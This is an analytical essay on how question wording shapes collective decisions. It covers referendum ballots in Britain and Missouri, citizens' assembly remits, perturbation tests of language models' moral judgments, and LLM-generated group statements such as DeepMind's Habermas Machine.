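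Discussion before the vote would not necessarily help. An assembly could spend months persuading people that a map was unfair, and a fifth of them could still vote to keep it by mistake. Organisers who send a proposal to a referendum should therefore test the ballot on people who have already formed an opinion, and check whether their votes match their opinions.

Tests should also cover the order of the questions, because many ballots carry several measures. In the same August poll, Saint Louis University found that 66% of voters opposed a new data centre in Missouri when that question came first, but 55% did when it followed a question about one in their own community. The 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. Opposition to a local data centre was 68% in one order and 70% in the other. This is a contrast effect, like the one in Schuman and Presser's abortion questions.

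### Official question testing in Britain

The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public. In interviews and group discussions, its researchers ask people what they think a question means and whether it seems to favour an answer. The Commission also consults campaigners and plain-language experts, then advises the parliament responsible for the question.

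For the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, the Scottish government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission concluded that "Do you agree" could lead people towards voting yes. It recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which the government accepted.

The first question proposed for the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. It mentioned only one of the two outcomes and gave that outcome the more positive answer. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with statements about remaining and leaving, and Parliament adopted both changes. The Commission had earlier examined a question about whether the UK should "be a member" and found that some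 people did not know it already was one, so, as in Pennsylvania, a question that left out the current position could mislead them.

Both changes follow from the principle that a question should describe the alternatives evenly. The interviews are good at revealing misunderstandings that the author of a question would never think of, but they involve too few people to measure how many votes a wording would change. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so if the original question had added two points to the vote for remaining, it would have reversed the result. An effect that large may be unlikely after a long campaign in which almost everyone learned what the choice was. A split-ballot survey could have estimated the effect. To detect a two-point shift with 80% power, it would have needed nearly 10,000 people per version, which is affordable for a national referendum.

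### Missouri's abortion amendment

Missouri judges have repeatedly decided how abortion measures are described to voters. ABC News' *Missouri judge says abortion-rights measure summary penned by GOP official is misleading* reports that a judge threw out an official's description of a 2024 measure to restore abortion rights, calling it "unfair, insufficient, inaccurate and misleading", and wrote a new one. Voters approved the measure that November.

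The legislature then proposed a second amendment that would repeal the first and ban most abortions. The secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, had to revise the official summary. In October 2025 a judge approved the revised summary as "fair and sufficient", although it still did not specifically mention that most abortions would be banned (Spoerre, 2025).

Two months later, three appeal judges ruled that the summary gave voters too little information and replaced it. KSMU's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite* (2025) gives both versions. In the old one, the amendment would "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024", with no explanation of what that section contained, and would "allow" abortions in emergencies and some other cases. Lawyers for Anna Fitz-James, who had submitted the original abortion-rights petition, argued that this wording suggested voters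 would be creating a right. The new version also uses "allow", but voters first read that the amendment would repeal existing rights, "including abortion through fetal viability". It also includes the twelve-week limit on the exception for rape and incest.

The new summary is clearly more informative, but nobody appears to have tested the two versions on voters, so its effect is unknown. In February 2026, Saint Louis University showed people the full ballot language and found the amendment ahead by 50% to 39%, after a later correction to the weighting. By August it was behind by 43% to 44%. The court rewrote the summary before both polls, so the rewrite cannot explain the fall in support between them, and the polls cannot show what effect it had. Voters rejected the amendment in November, according to ABC News' *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive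 freedom'* (2026). *Three maps show how Missouri’s support for abortion rights grew* (Merchant, 2026) found, in preliminary results, more support for abortion rights than two years earlier in all but 11 counties.

The amendment also prohibited gender transition procedures for minors. KBIA (2026) reports that support for abortion rights had been fairly stable for four years, and that views on gender transition could explain the amendment's early lead. Two split-ballot tests would help to separate the explanations. The first would compare the old and new summaries of the same amendment. A difference in responses would show that at least one summary misled people. The second would compare the amendment with a version without the gender transition clause. People could reasonably answer differently in this test, because the two versions are different proposals.

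A third test could add that Missouri already banned this care for minors, a fact the court's summary omitted. Some people may have supported the whole amendment because they thought the ban depended on it.

### How a remit shapes an assembly's recommendations

A ballot question comes at the end of a deliberative process, but an assembly's remit comes at the beginning and affects which experts the organisers invite, how they divide up the time and which proposals seem relevant. An assembly may discuss its remit well without ever considering whether it was the right question.

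*Framing the Remit* (Carson) gives an example from the research director of an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries. A council in Queensland asked jurors how to manage the Noosa River better and what role the council should play. The council wanted to know whether to take over management of the river, but the question didn't make this clear, and the jurors were sidetracked into debating how well the river was already managed.

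A question can also lean one way without determining the answer. South Australia asked a jury under what circumstances, "if any", the state could "pursue the opportunity" to store other countries' nuclear waste. "Opportunity" makes the idea sound attractive, but "if any" allowed jurors to reject it. In 2016 about two-thirds of them said the state should not pursue it under any circumstances.

In the best-documented comparison, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) observed two national assemblies on climate change and examined how their design influenced their recommendations (*Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*).

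| | Climate Assembly UK | French Citizens' Convention for Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | How to reach net zero emissions by 2050 | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice" |
| Who chose it | Parliamentary committees and their advisers | The government, in negotiation with a civil society group |
| Members | 108, selected partly to match the public's attitudes to climate change | 150, not selected by attitude, and more favourable to climate policy than the public |
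| Main task | Judging options that experts had prepared | Writing proposals with expert support |
| Main period | Four months | Nine months |

The French convention made more far-reaching proposals, including a law against ecocide (severe damage to the environment) and extensive regulation of advertising. Demski and colleagues suggest that its broader remit allowed members to consider such ideas. The British remit was more technical, and members rarely discussed questions about political and economic power.

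The British target date shows how a remit can make a recommendation hard to interpret. Near the end, members voted on two proposals to reach net zero before 2050, and neither won a majority. But the whole assembly had assumed a target date of 2050, and nobody had presented evidence for an earlier one. A government could still cite the votes as evidence that informed citizens didn't want faster action.

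The options that organisers prepare can matter as much as the remit. The British members who discussed travel ranked three visions, each a package of policies. Their first choices were split evenly between two, so the final report combined them. It recommended banning sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and reducing car use by 2 to 5% per decade. The rejected package would have cut car use by 10% per decade. Because members voted on whole packages, their votes don't show whether they objected to that figure or to something else. The French convention had a similar problem, since its members voted on blocks of proposals.

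A remit can also be too broad for the time available. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, studied the British assembly through surveys, interviews and observation. To cover the subject in a few weekends, the organisers divided members into three topic groups. Each group voted alone on some of the recommendations for its topic, so the assembly's view on these points was that of about 36 people. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 5 (not at all), members' average rating of their influence on decisions went from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third, when they voted in these groups.

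The committees had also told the organisers what to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and emissions from imported goods. Some members asked why freight was missing. A reader of the final report could easily think it was left out because the public wasn't interested.

### Why comparing two assemblies is weak evidence

These studies show that the organisers' choices limited what members could recommend, but not how much of the difference between the assemblies was due to the wording of the remit. The French members had more time, wrote their own proposals and were more favourable to climate policy than the French public, and any of these could have produced bolder recommendations. The convention was also partly a response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a carbon tax, so social justice would probably have come up whatever the question was.

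The British assembly is some evidence against a strong effect of wording. Its remit did not mention justice, but fairness still became an important theme. Demski and colleagues suggest that experts may have introduced it, or that members already cared about it. They describe their work as a reflective comparison, not a systematic analysis, and acknowledge that other observers might disagree with their account.

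The two remits also set different tasks. An assembly that has to reduce emissions fairly should recommend different things from one that only has to reduce them, so a difference between their recommendations isn't an error. But reporting either set of recommendations as simply what the public wants is misleading.

A fair test would randomly assign many small panels to different remits and give them the same experts and briefing materials. It could use two questions proposed for a panel on the City of Melbourne's ten-year budget. The city asked the panel how Melbourne could remain "one of the most liveable cities in the world" while keeping its finances strong. The organisation Carson works for had recommended "How can we live within our means?" instead. Carson prefers the shorter question because it makes the trade-off clearer, but it also seems more likely to make people think of cuts.

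Suppose ten panels received each question, and researchers recorded whether each panel recommended cutting services, without knowing which question it had received. If eight panels recommended cuts under one question and two under the other, the difference would be statistically significant. A difference of seven to three would not be, so a test of this size could detect only very large effects. Researchers could learn more from the same panels by also recording the size of each panel's proposed budget and its members' private votes.

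Elstub and colleagues propose that the commissioning body choose a broad subject and that the members choose the specific question after receiving some initial information. Organisers would have less control over the remit but would still control the information. The experiment could include a third set of panels that saw both Melbourne questions at the start and decided for themselves what to answer. Seeing both descriptions nearly eliminated the framing effect in Druckman's experiment, and it might also help people notice what a remit leaves out.

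## Testing language models that answer moral questions

Some researchers propose using language models in place of people in moral surveys, and companies use them to judge more cases than any panel could read. Developers also train the models partly on people's ratings of good and bad answers. In each case, people could mistake a model's sensitivity to wording for a fact about public opinion.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a survey of moral values about 1,030 times, treating each run as a separate respondent. When asked for its political views, the model almost always chose whichever option came last. When the options ran from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", 99.6% of the replies were "strongly conservative". When the order was reversed, 99.3% were "strongly liberal".

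A model's errors on individual situations are harder to spot when its answers look right overall. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation requires only that a model put the situations in roughly the right order, so it doesn't show whether people rate a situation above or below a given threshold.

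Training could also spread a framing effect. If people rate a model's answers under one wording and developers train the model on those ratings, the wording may influence how the model judges many later cases.

### How to run the test

A perturbation test on a model has four steps:

1. Fix the facts of the case, the available actions and the people affected.
2. Change one feature at a time, such as surface wording, negation, option order, point of view or answer format. As with people, the researcher must first decide whether the change ought to matter.
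3. Repeat every version, including the original. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the repeats show how large the noise floor is.
4. Report both the average answer and the flip rate, meaning the share of individual cases in which the verdict changes.

The flip rate matters because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If rewording 100 complaints turns 15 verdicts from yes to no and another 15 from no to yes, the percentage upheld stays the same, but 30 people get a different decision.

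Repeating one prompt many times doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on the wording. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in 99.2%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the wording might, because every request asked for advice in the same way. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

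### Small edits, point of view and answer format

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on everyday conflicts. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say they needed more information.

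Another model rewrote each post. It made small edits, such as removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. It also changed the point of view, retelling the story in the third person or in a first-person style without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the answer format. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate message that sets out how the model should behave), or gave the model the story with no instructions.

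| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Small edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

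The first column of figures is Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor, and the others are flip rates. They conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond noise, which is roughly right, but their comparison understates the edits' effect. If a model departs from its usual verdict 3% of the time, three runs will show some disagreement in about 9% of cases, but a single new answer will differ from the usual one in only about 3%. The flip rates come from single new answers, so the fair noise floor is probably between 3 and 6%, and small edits seem to have a slight effect.

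The effect of point of view is much too large to be noise, but it isn't necessarily an error. A reader can reasonably be more suspicious of someone telling their own side of a story than of a neutral narrator. The prompts also varied to suit each style of narration, which may explain some of the effect.

Without instructions, models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the standard format, and 21% of replies contained no clear verdict. Many gave supportive advice. A model sorted these replies into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% flip rate reflects uncertain sorting.

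The answer-format figures come from 100 unedited posts, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The format tests therefore had a larger share of close cases, so the table exaggerates how much more format matters than small edits. Verdicts flipped most often when a model had already given different answers to the identical prompt. People's moral choices are also least stable when the decision is close.

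### Adding the word "not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested how negation affects the answers of 16 models to 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", 30 times each. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first statement, or disagreement with the second, as endorsing the robbery.

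| Models | Endorsed the action, "should" | Endorsed the action, "should not" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% | 23% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 34% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 79% |

The last column, which follows from the one before it, explains the dramatic result for the small models. They agreed with about a quarter of the statements, whether or not these contained "not". They mostly disagreed with whatever they read, rather than becoming more favorable to robbery when someone argued against it.

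Rejecting both statements is consistent if the action is optional, but that doesn't seem to explain the results. Two people read 198 of the replies, including the reasons, and found only one that treated the action as permissible but not required.

Their reading revealed a bigger problem with the agree/disagree count, which treated 102 replies as endorsements when 39 of them did not endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasons opposed it. For the robbery, the American models' apparent support rose from 40% to 98% when "not" was added. It is unlikely that eight commercial models almost unanimously favoured robbing the store. The prompt didn't explain what agreement referred to, so "disagree" may often have expressed disapproval of the robbery.

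Based on the human readings, support for the actions was about 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a shift of only 8 points. This estimate uses few replies and combines all 16 models, so opposite shifts could partly cancel out. But it suggests that much of the apparent effect of negation came from the answer format.

### Are models more biased than people?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first experiment, in which a representative sample of 285 Americans and three models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3) responded to 22 dilemmas. Omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, was stronger in the models than in people. Cheung and colleagues found this again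 in a second experiment with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not share.

Another test used everyday disputes from Reddit. One version of the question was whether someone was wrong to do something, and the other was whether they would be wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models.

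*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that it is too simple to read these results as exaggerated human biases plus an extra bias toward "no". In a yes/no question, "no" is a word, a place in the list of options and a negative verdict, and any of these could make a model favor it. Huang separated their effects by asking ten models about 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, collecting 1.35 million answers.

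Each dilemma offered a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Someone who supports breaking the rule should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?" A consistent model would support breaking the rule equally often whichever question it was asked.

### What balancing the options removes and hides

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very inconsistent. The table shows its support for breaking the rule when "yes" meant breaking it, minus its support when "no" meant breaking it.

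| Order of the options | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| "Yes" first, "no" second | −91 points |
| "No" first, "yes" second | −49 points |
| Average of both orders | −70 points |

(Huang reports the first and last figures, and the middle one follows from them.) The model was biased toward "no" in both orders, but more strongly when "no" came last. Half the difference between the orders, 21 points, is the effect of the last position. Using each order half the time cancels that effect but leaves a 70-point bias toward "no" that doesn't depend on position. To cancel this as well, the researcher has to ask both the "approve" and the "oppose" questions and average the support for breaking the rule.

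Averaging a model's answers across different option orders can make a habit of choosing by position look like a considered opinion. GPT-3.5, for example, chose the last political option each time. If researchers had balanced the order of the options, they would have reported that about half of its replies were strongly liberal and half were strongly conservative, which would look like a deeply divided public. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each order as well as the average.

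Balancing can also miss a bias altogether. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, had a difference of −8 points in the ordinary test and −3 after balancing the order, and neither was clearly different from zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. The model's support for breaking the rule was 42 points higher when expressing it meant affirming a statement ("I approve") than when it meant denying one ("I do not oppose"). Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, but in a yes/no question, a separate bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled this tendency.

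On the ordinary test, Sonnet 4.5 was the worst model in Huang's study and Luna was among the best, even though Luna had the strongest bias toward affirmative verdicts. So the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues measured may not be a single trait, and it doesn't show that models are more morally cautious than people. Two models could have the same gap for different reasons, and a model with no gap could have two biases that cancel out.

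The practical finding still holds, since rewording the question changed the models' answers more than people's. We don't know why those particular models preferred "no", because Huang tested later ones. Huang also didn't test the separated versions on people, so the small 4.6-point difference in people's answers might also be the sum of larger effects in opposite directions.

The same problem affects some measurements of omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. The first version asks whether to have a friend put it down, and the second asks whether to stop a friend who is about to. Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, because it means doing nothing, whether or not the deer is put down. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, on dilemmas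 that Lee and colleagues selected as especially likely to reveal the bias.

But a model biased toward answering "no" would also answer "no" to both questions. Adding the question "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would distinguish the two explanations, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

### Changes that ought to matter

Tests of models, like tests of people, should include some changes that are morally relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) changed dilemmas about breaking a moral rule in three ways: stating the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and making the people at risk relatives instead of strangers. People disagree about how much each change should count, but none is merely a change of wording. To keep wording and order from confusing the results, Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three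 question formats, two option orders and ten repeats.

Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people also became more willing, but different details influenced them most. Making the victims relatives had the largest effect on people (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (about 10) and stated benefits (8). For most models, stated benefits had the largest effect.

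Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers on the same dilemmas as people did when the descriptions changed. GPT-4o mini matched the public's overall position (for, against or undecided) on 65% of the dilemmas, but the correlations between its changes and people's ranged from only 0.28 to 0.50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.09 when relatives replaced strangers. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 20 dilemmas, but they are still evidence against using a model to predict how a new description would change public opinion, even if the model reproduces current poll results.

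### More stable answers on political questions

Models can be much more consistent than the results so far suggest. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models how they would vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions about American politics. With randomness set to the minimum, the median model scored above 0.95 for consistency when the same prompt was repeated, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Shuffling the answer options made little difference except to Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. The main conclusions also held with reworded prompts and without instructions to play a voter, judge or legislator.

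This may be partly because models' training data includes a lot of text about which party supports which bill, whereas a moral dilemma has no party line. The conclusions are also about a model's overall political position, which averages over many questions, so some individual answers could flip without changing it. Stability on familiar political questions is good evidence about those questions, but researchers who want to use a model on a new moral dilemma still have to test it on that dilemma.

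### Which models the results cover

| Source | Changes tested | Models include |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Yes/no, action or inaction | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Small edits, point of view, answer format | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B |
| Elkins and Chun | Negation | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 |
| Huang | Answer word, position, label and verdict | Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3 Flash |
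| Lee and colleagues | Action or inaction | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3.5-27B |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Morally relevant changes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini |

Huang tested the most recent models in these studies, but stronger ones have come out since, and it would be risky to assume that they no longer have the problem. Lee and colleagues compared two models from each of three families and found less omission bias in the larger one (for Llama 3.1, 11% against 49% in the smaller). But in Huang's study, neither size nor release date predicted which models had the smallest biases, and every configuration showed at least one bias. Anyone who relies on a model for moral judgments should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

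### Averaging over prompts

The simplest way to refine a model's verdict is to ask the question in many balanced forms and average the answers. This works well against biases the researcher knows how to balance. Huang compared the balanced average with two other methods. One used rating scales, and the other let the model state its decision in its own words, which a second model then classified. Across the dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the rating scales and agreed equally well with the balanced average.

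Free text is a promising alternative because there are no set answer words or labels to bias the model. In Huang's test, 97.5% of the replies clearly chose a course of action, and two models from different companies classified 99.3% of them the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got far more replies with no verdict when they removed the instructions, probably because they hadn't asked for a decision. It may be best to ask explicitly for a choice but leave the wording of the answer open.

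Averaging language models' answers, like rotating the wordings of a poll, can cancel errors without correcting them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs included physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Reversing the order of the options changed the resulting ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

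When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all the sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking did not match the one from any individual set, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that these three models had shown stable priorities. Some variation between sets is legitimate because they contained wrongs of different severity, but the order of two options should not affect a model's answer.

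### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering seems to help models more than it helped the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Turning on reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's 91-point difference in Huang's test by 70 points, and the differences for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 by about 30 points each. Elkins and Chun measured the largest swing across four framings, two of which changed more than the negation. That swing was 57% smaller in the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 than in the ordinary version.

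More reasoning reduces some biases more than others. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the bias toward the last position but not the bias toward the answer word. Luna's bias toward affirmative verdicts fell from 42 to 22 points as reasoning increased, while its result on the ordinary yes/no test stayed about the same. Requesting more reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do it. On the low setting, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning in 99% of its replies.

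Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report less encouraging results. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the tests of answer format. Ordinary models changed roughly 22 to 28% when the format still included instructions. The two groups were mostly different models, so the small gap can't be attributed to reasoning. Reasoning traces in which a model rechecked its conclusion were more common in the unstable cases, but hard cases could cause both the rechecking and the instability.

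The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by telling models to think step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it. Telling models to give a tentative answer and argue against it, or to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma, made the bias worse on average. The instructions that reduced the bias also made models more likely to choose action in both versions of a dilemma, which is just as inconsistent.

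The failure of the imagined version fits the experiments on people, in which seeing the opposite description helped but instructions to consider other descriptions made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues never showed the models the reversed dilemma, so the more promising approach has yet to be tested.

### Panels of models and discussion between them

A panel of different models can cancel biases only if its members' biases differ. In the ordinary yes/no test, five of the configurations in Huang's study had differences of −91 points (Sonnet 4.5), −74 (Haiku 4.5), −8 (Luna), +1 (GPT-5.4-mini) and +7 (Sonnet 5). Averaging their answers would give a difference of −33 points, much smaller than the worst member's but far larger than those of the three best. A researcher who had tested the models first would do better to drop the two unstable ones or take a majority vote, which the three steadier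 models could decide if they agreed.

Wording also affects how often models on a panel agree. In Elkins and Chun's test, pairs of models gave matching verdicts 73% of the time when the question used "should" and 59% when it used "should not". If an organisation sends a case to human reviewers whenever its models disagree, the question's wording will partly determine which cases people review.

Discussion between models might do more than a vote if the models point out things that others missed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 runs with groups of five model agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and some groups mixed models from different companies. A third of the runs had no discussion, to show how much the answers would change without it.

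Flechtner used an index from −1 to 1 to measure whether people or models who share the same concerns also favour the same policies. Human assemblies gained about 0.10 on this index from deliberation. Model groups gained about 0.03 when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, and the margin of error included zero. The model groups did worst on ethically contested topics. Their discussions were as polite and well justified as human ones but rarely contained real disagreement. Before discussion, the agents' views were only about a third as far apart as people's, or half as far apart in the mixed groups.

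Giving the agents profiles based on real participants made their starting views more varied than people's, but the index did not improve. The pilot had 60 discussions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

None of this measures framing effects, because the groups did not receive different versions of the same question. But it suggests that a group of similar models that have all read one version may help little, because models with nearly the same views are likely to overlook the same missing description.

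A direct test could copy the design of Druckman's experiment on people. Some groups of agents would all read the same version of a question, while other groups would include agents that had read different versions. A single model would read both versions and answer alone.

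## Testing summaries that language models write of a group's views

If organisers use a language model to summarise what people have written, the model can influence the collective verdict without answering the moral question. Few officials will read a thousand comments, so in practice the summary becomes the group's view. If the model leaves out an objection, anyone who reads only the summary won't learn of it.

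A perturbation test can look for two faults. One is instability, where the same opinions produce different summaries when something irrelevant changes, such as the order in which the model reads them. The other is sensitivity to phrasing, where two accurate summaries of the same opinions win different levels of support. A model that always produced the same summary would be stable, even if an equally accurate wording would have reversed the vote.

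### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but they never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

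1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
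5. The participants rank these statements themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms. The participants rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues trained one member of each of 75 groups to write statements and offered a bonus for popular ones. Participants preferred the system's statement to the person's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Participants also preferred the statement revised after their criticisms to the original in 64% to 68% of choices, and a further experiment showed that this was not just because people saw the revised one later.

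The statements also changed people's minds. The gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing within a group grew by about 8 points on average, so groups became less divided. It did not grow among 372 people who read each other's opinions without a group statement. In about two-thirds of cases, participants said the final statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. If people adopt a statement as their own view, its wording can affect what they believe.

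In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Either change would reverse the result of a majority vote. But all the groups answered the same wording of each question, so the assembly, like the Deliberative Polls, did not test for framing effects.

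### Choosing the wording that people will endorse

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the candidate statements in the simulated election can and should explore different framings and compromises, so that the reward model can pick between them. They also note that the election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed. Some of that success surely comes from finding better compromises, but some could come from finding better phrases, which is a separate problem.

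Suppose all 16 candidate statements express the same compromise, and wording alone gives their endorsement rates a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model that predicted endorsement perfectly would therefore pick a statement with about 7 points more endorsement than the average candidate, without bringing anyone closer to agreement. The human mediators wrote only one statement each, so they couldn't benefit from this kind of selection.

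To measure how a summary's wording affects endorsement, researchers could ask readers to identify candidate summaries that state the same positions as the winner, then randomly assign participants to see either the winner or one of those candidates. Any extra endorsement for the winner would be due to its wording.

A group can also strongly endorse a statement that goes beyond what its members said. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a group that discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. This may be good mediation, since a mediator's job includes proposing compromises, but it is an inaccurate report of what the group thought beforehand.

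### Does the order of the opinions matter?

A model has to read the opinions in some order. In an earlier version of this research, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues put the opinions in a new random order each time the model drafted a candidate statement. They also reshuffled the opinions throughout training so that the model would learn to ignore their order. The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't describe how the Habermas Machine ordered opinions, and none of its main results compares statements produced from different orders.

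Shuffling the list stops the person at the top from having a consistent advantage, but two runs may still disagree. If a model gives more weight to whatever comes first, a single draft from a shuffled list favours somebody at random. Drafting 16 candidates from 16 different orders is better, because a candidate that neglects someone can lose the election. Researchers could use the data that DeepMind has published to begin testing whether this makes the winning statement stable, because the system produced several statements from the same opinions.

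The order of the source texts affects some summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to be neutral and represent all sides fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning to the article that came first, whatever its stance. There was no clear difference between coming second and coming third.

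The effect was modest. Position accounted for about 4 to 7% of the variation in the similarity scores, and Ma found no significant effect on shared wording or on a measure of factual consistency. A summary can be closer in meaning to one article without omitting the other side's arguments, and Ma did not test whether readers would notice the difference. Still, a consistent bias could matter if organisers sort comments before summarising them, for example by listing supporters before opponents. Ma cites a study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could produce summaries that favoured whichever group came first.

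### A test of stability

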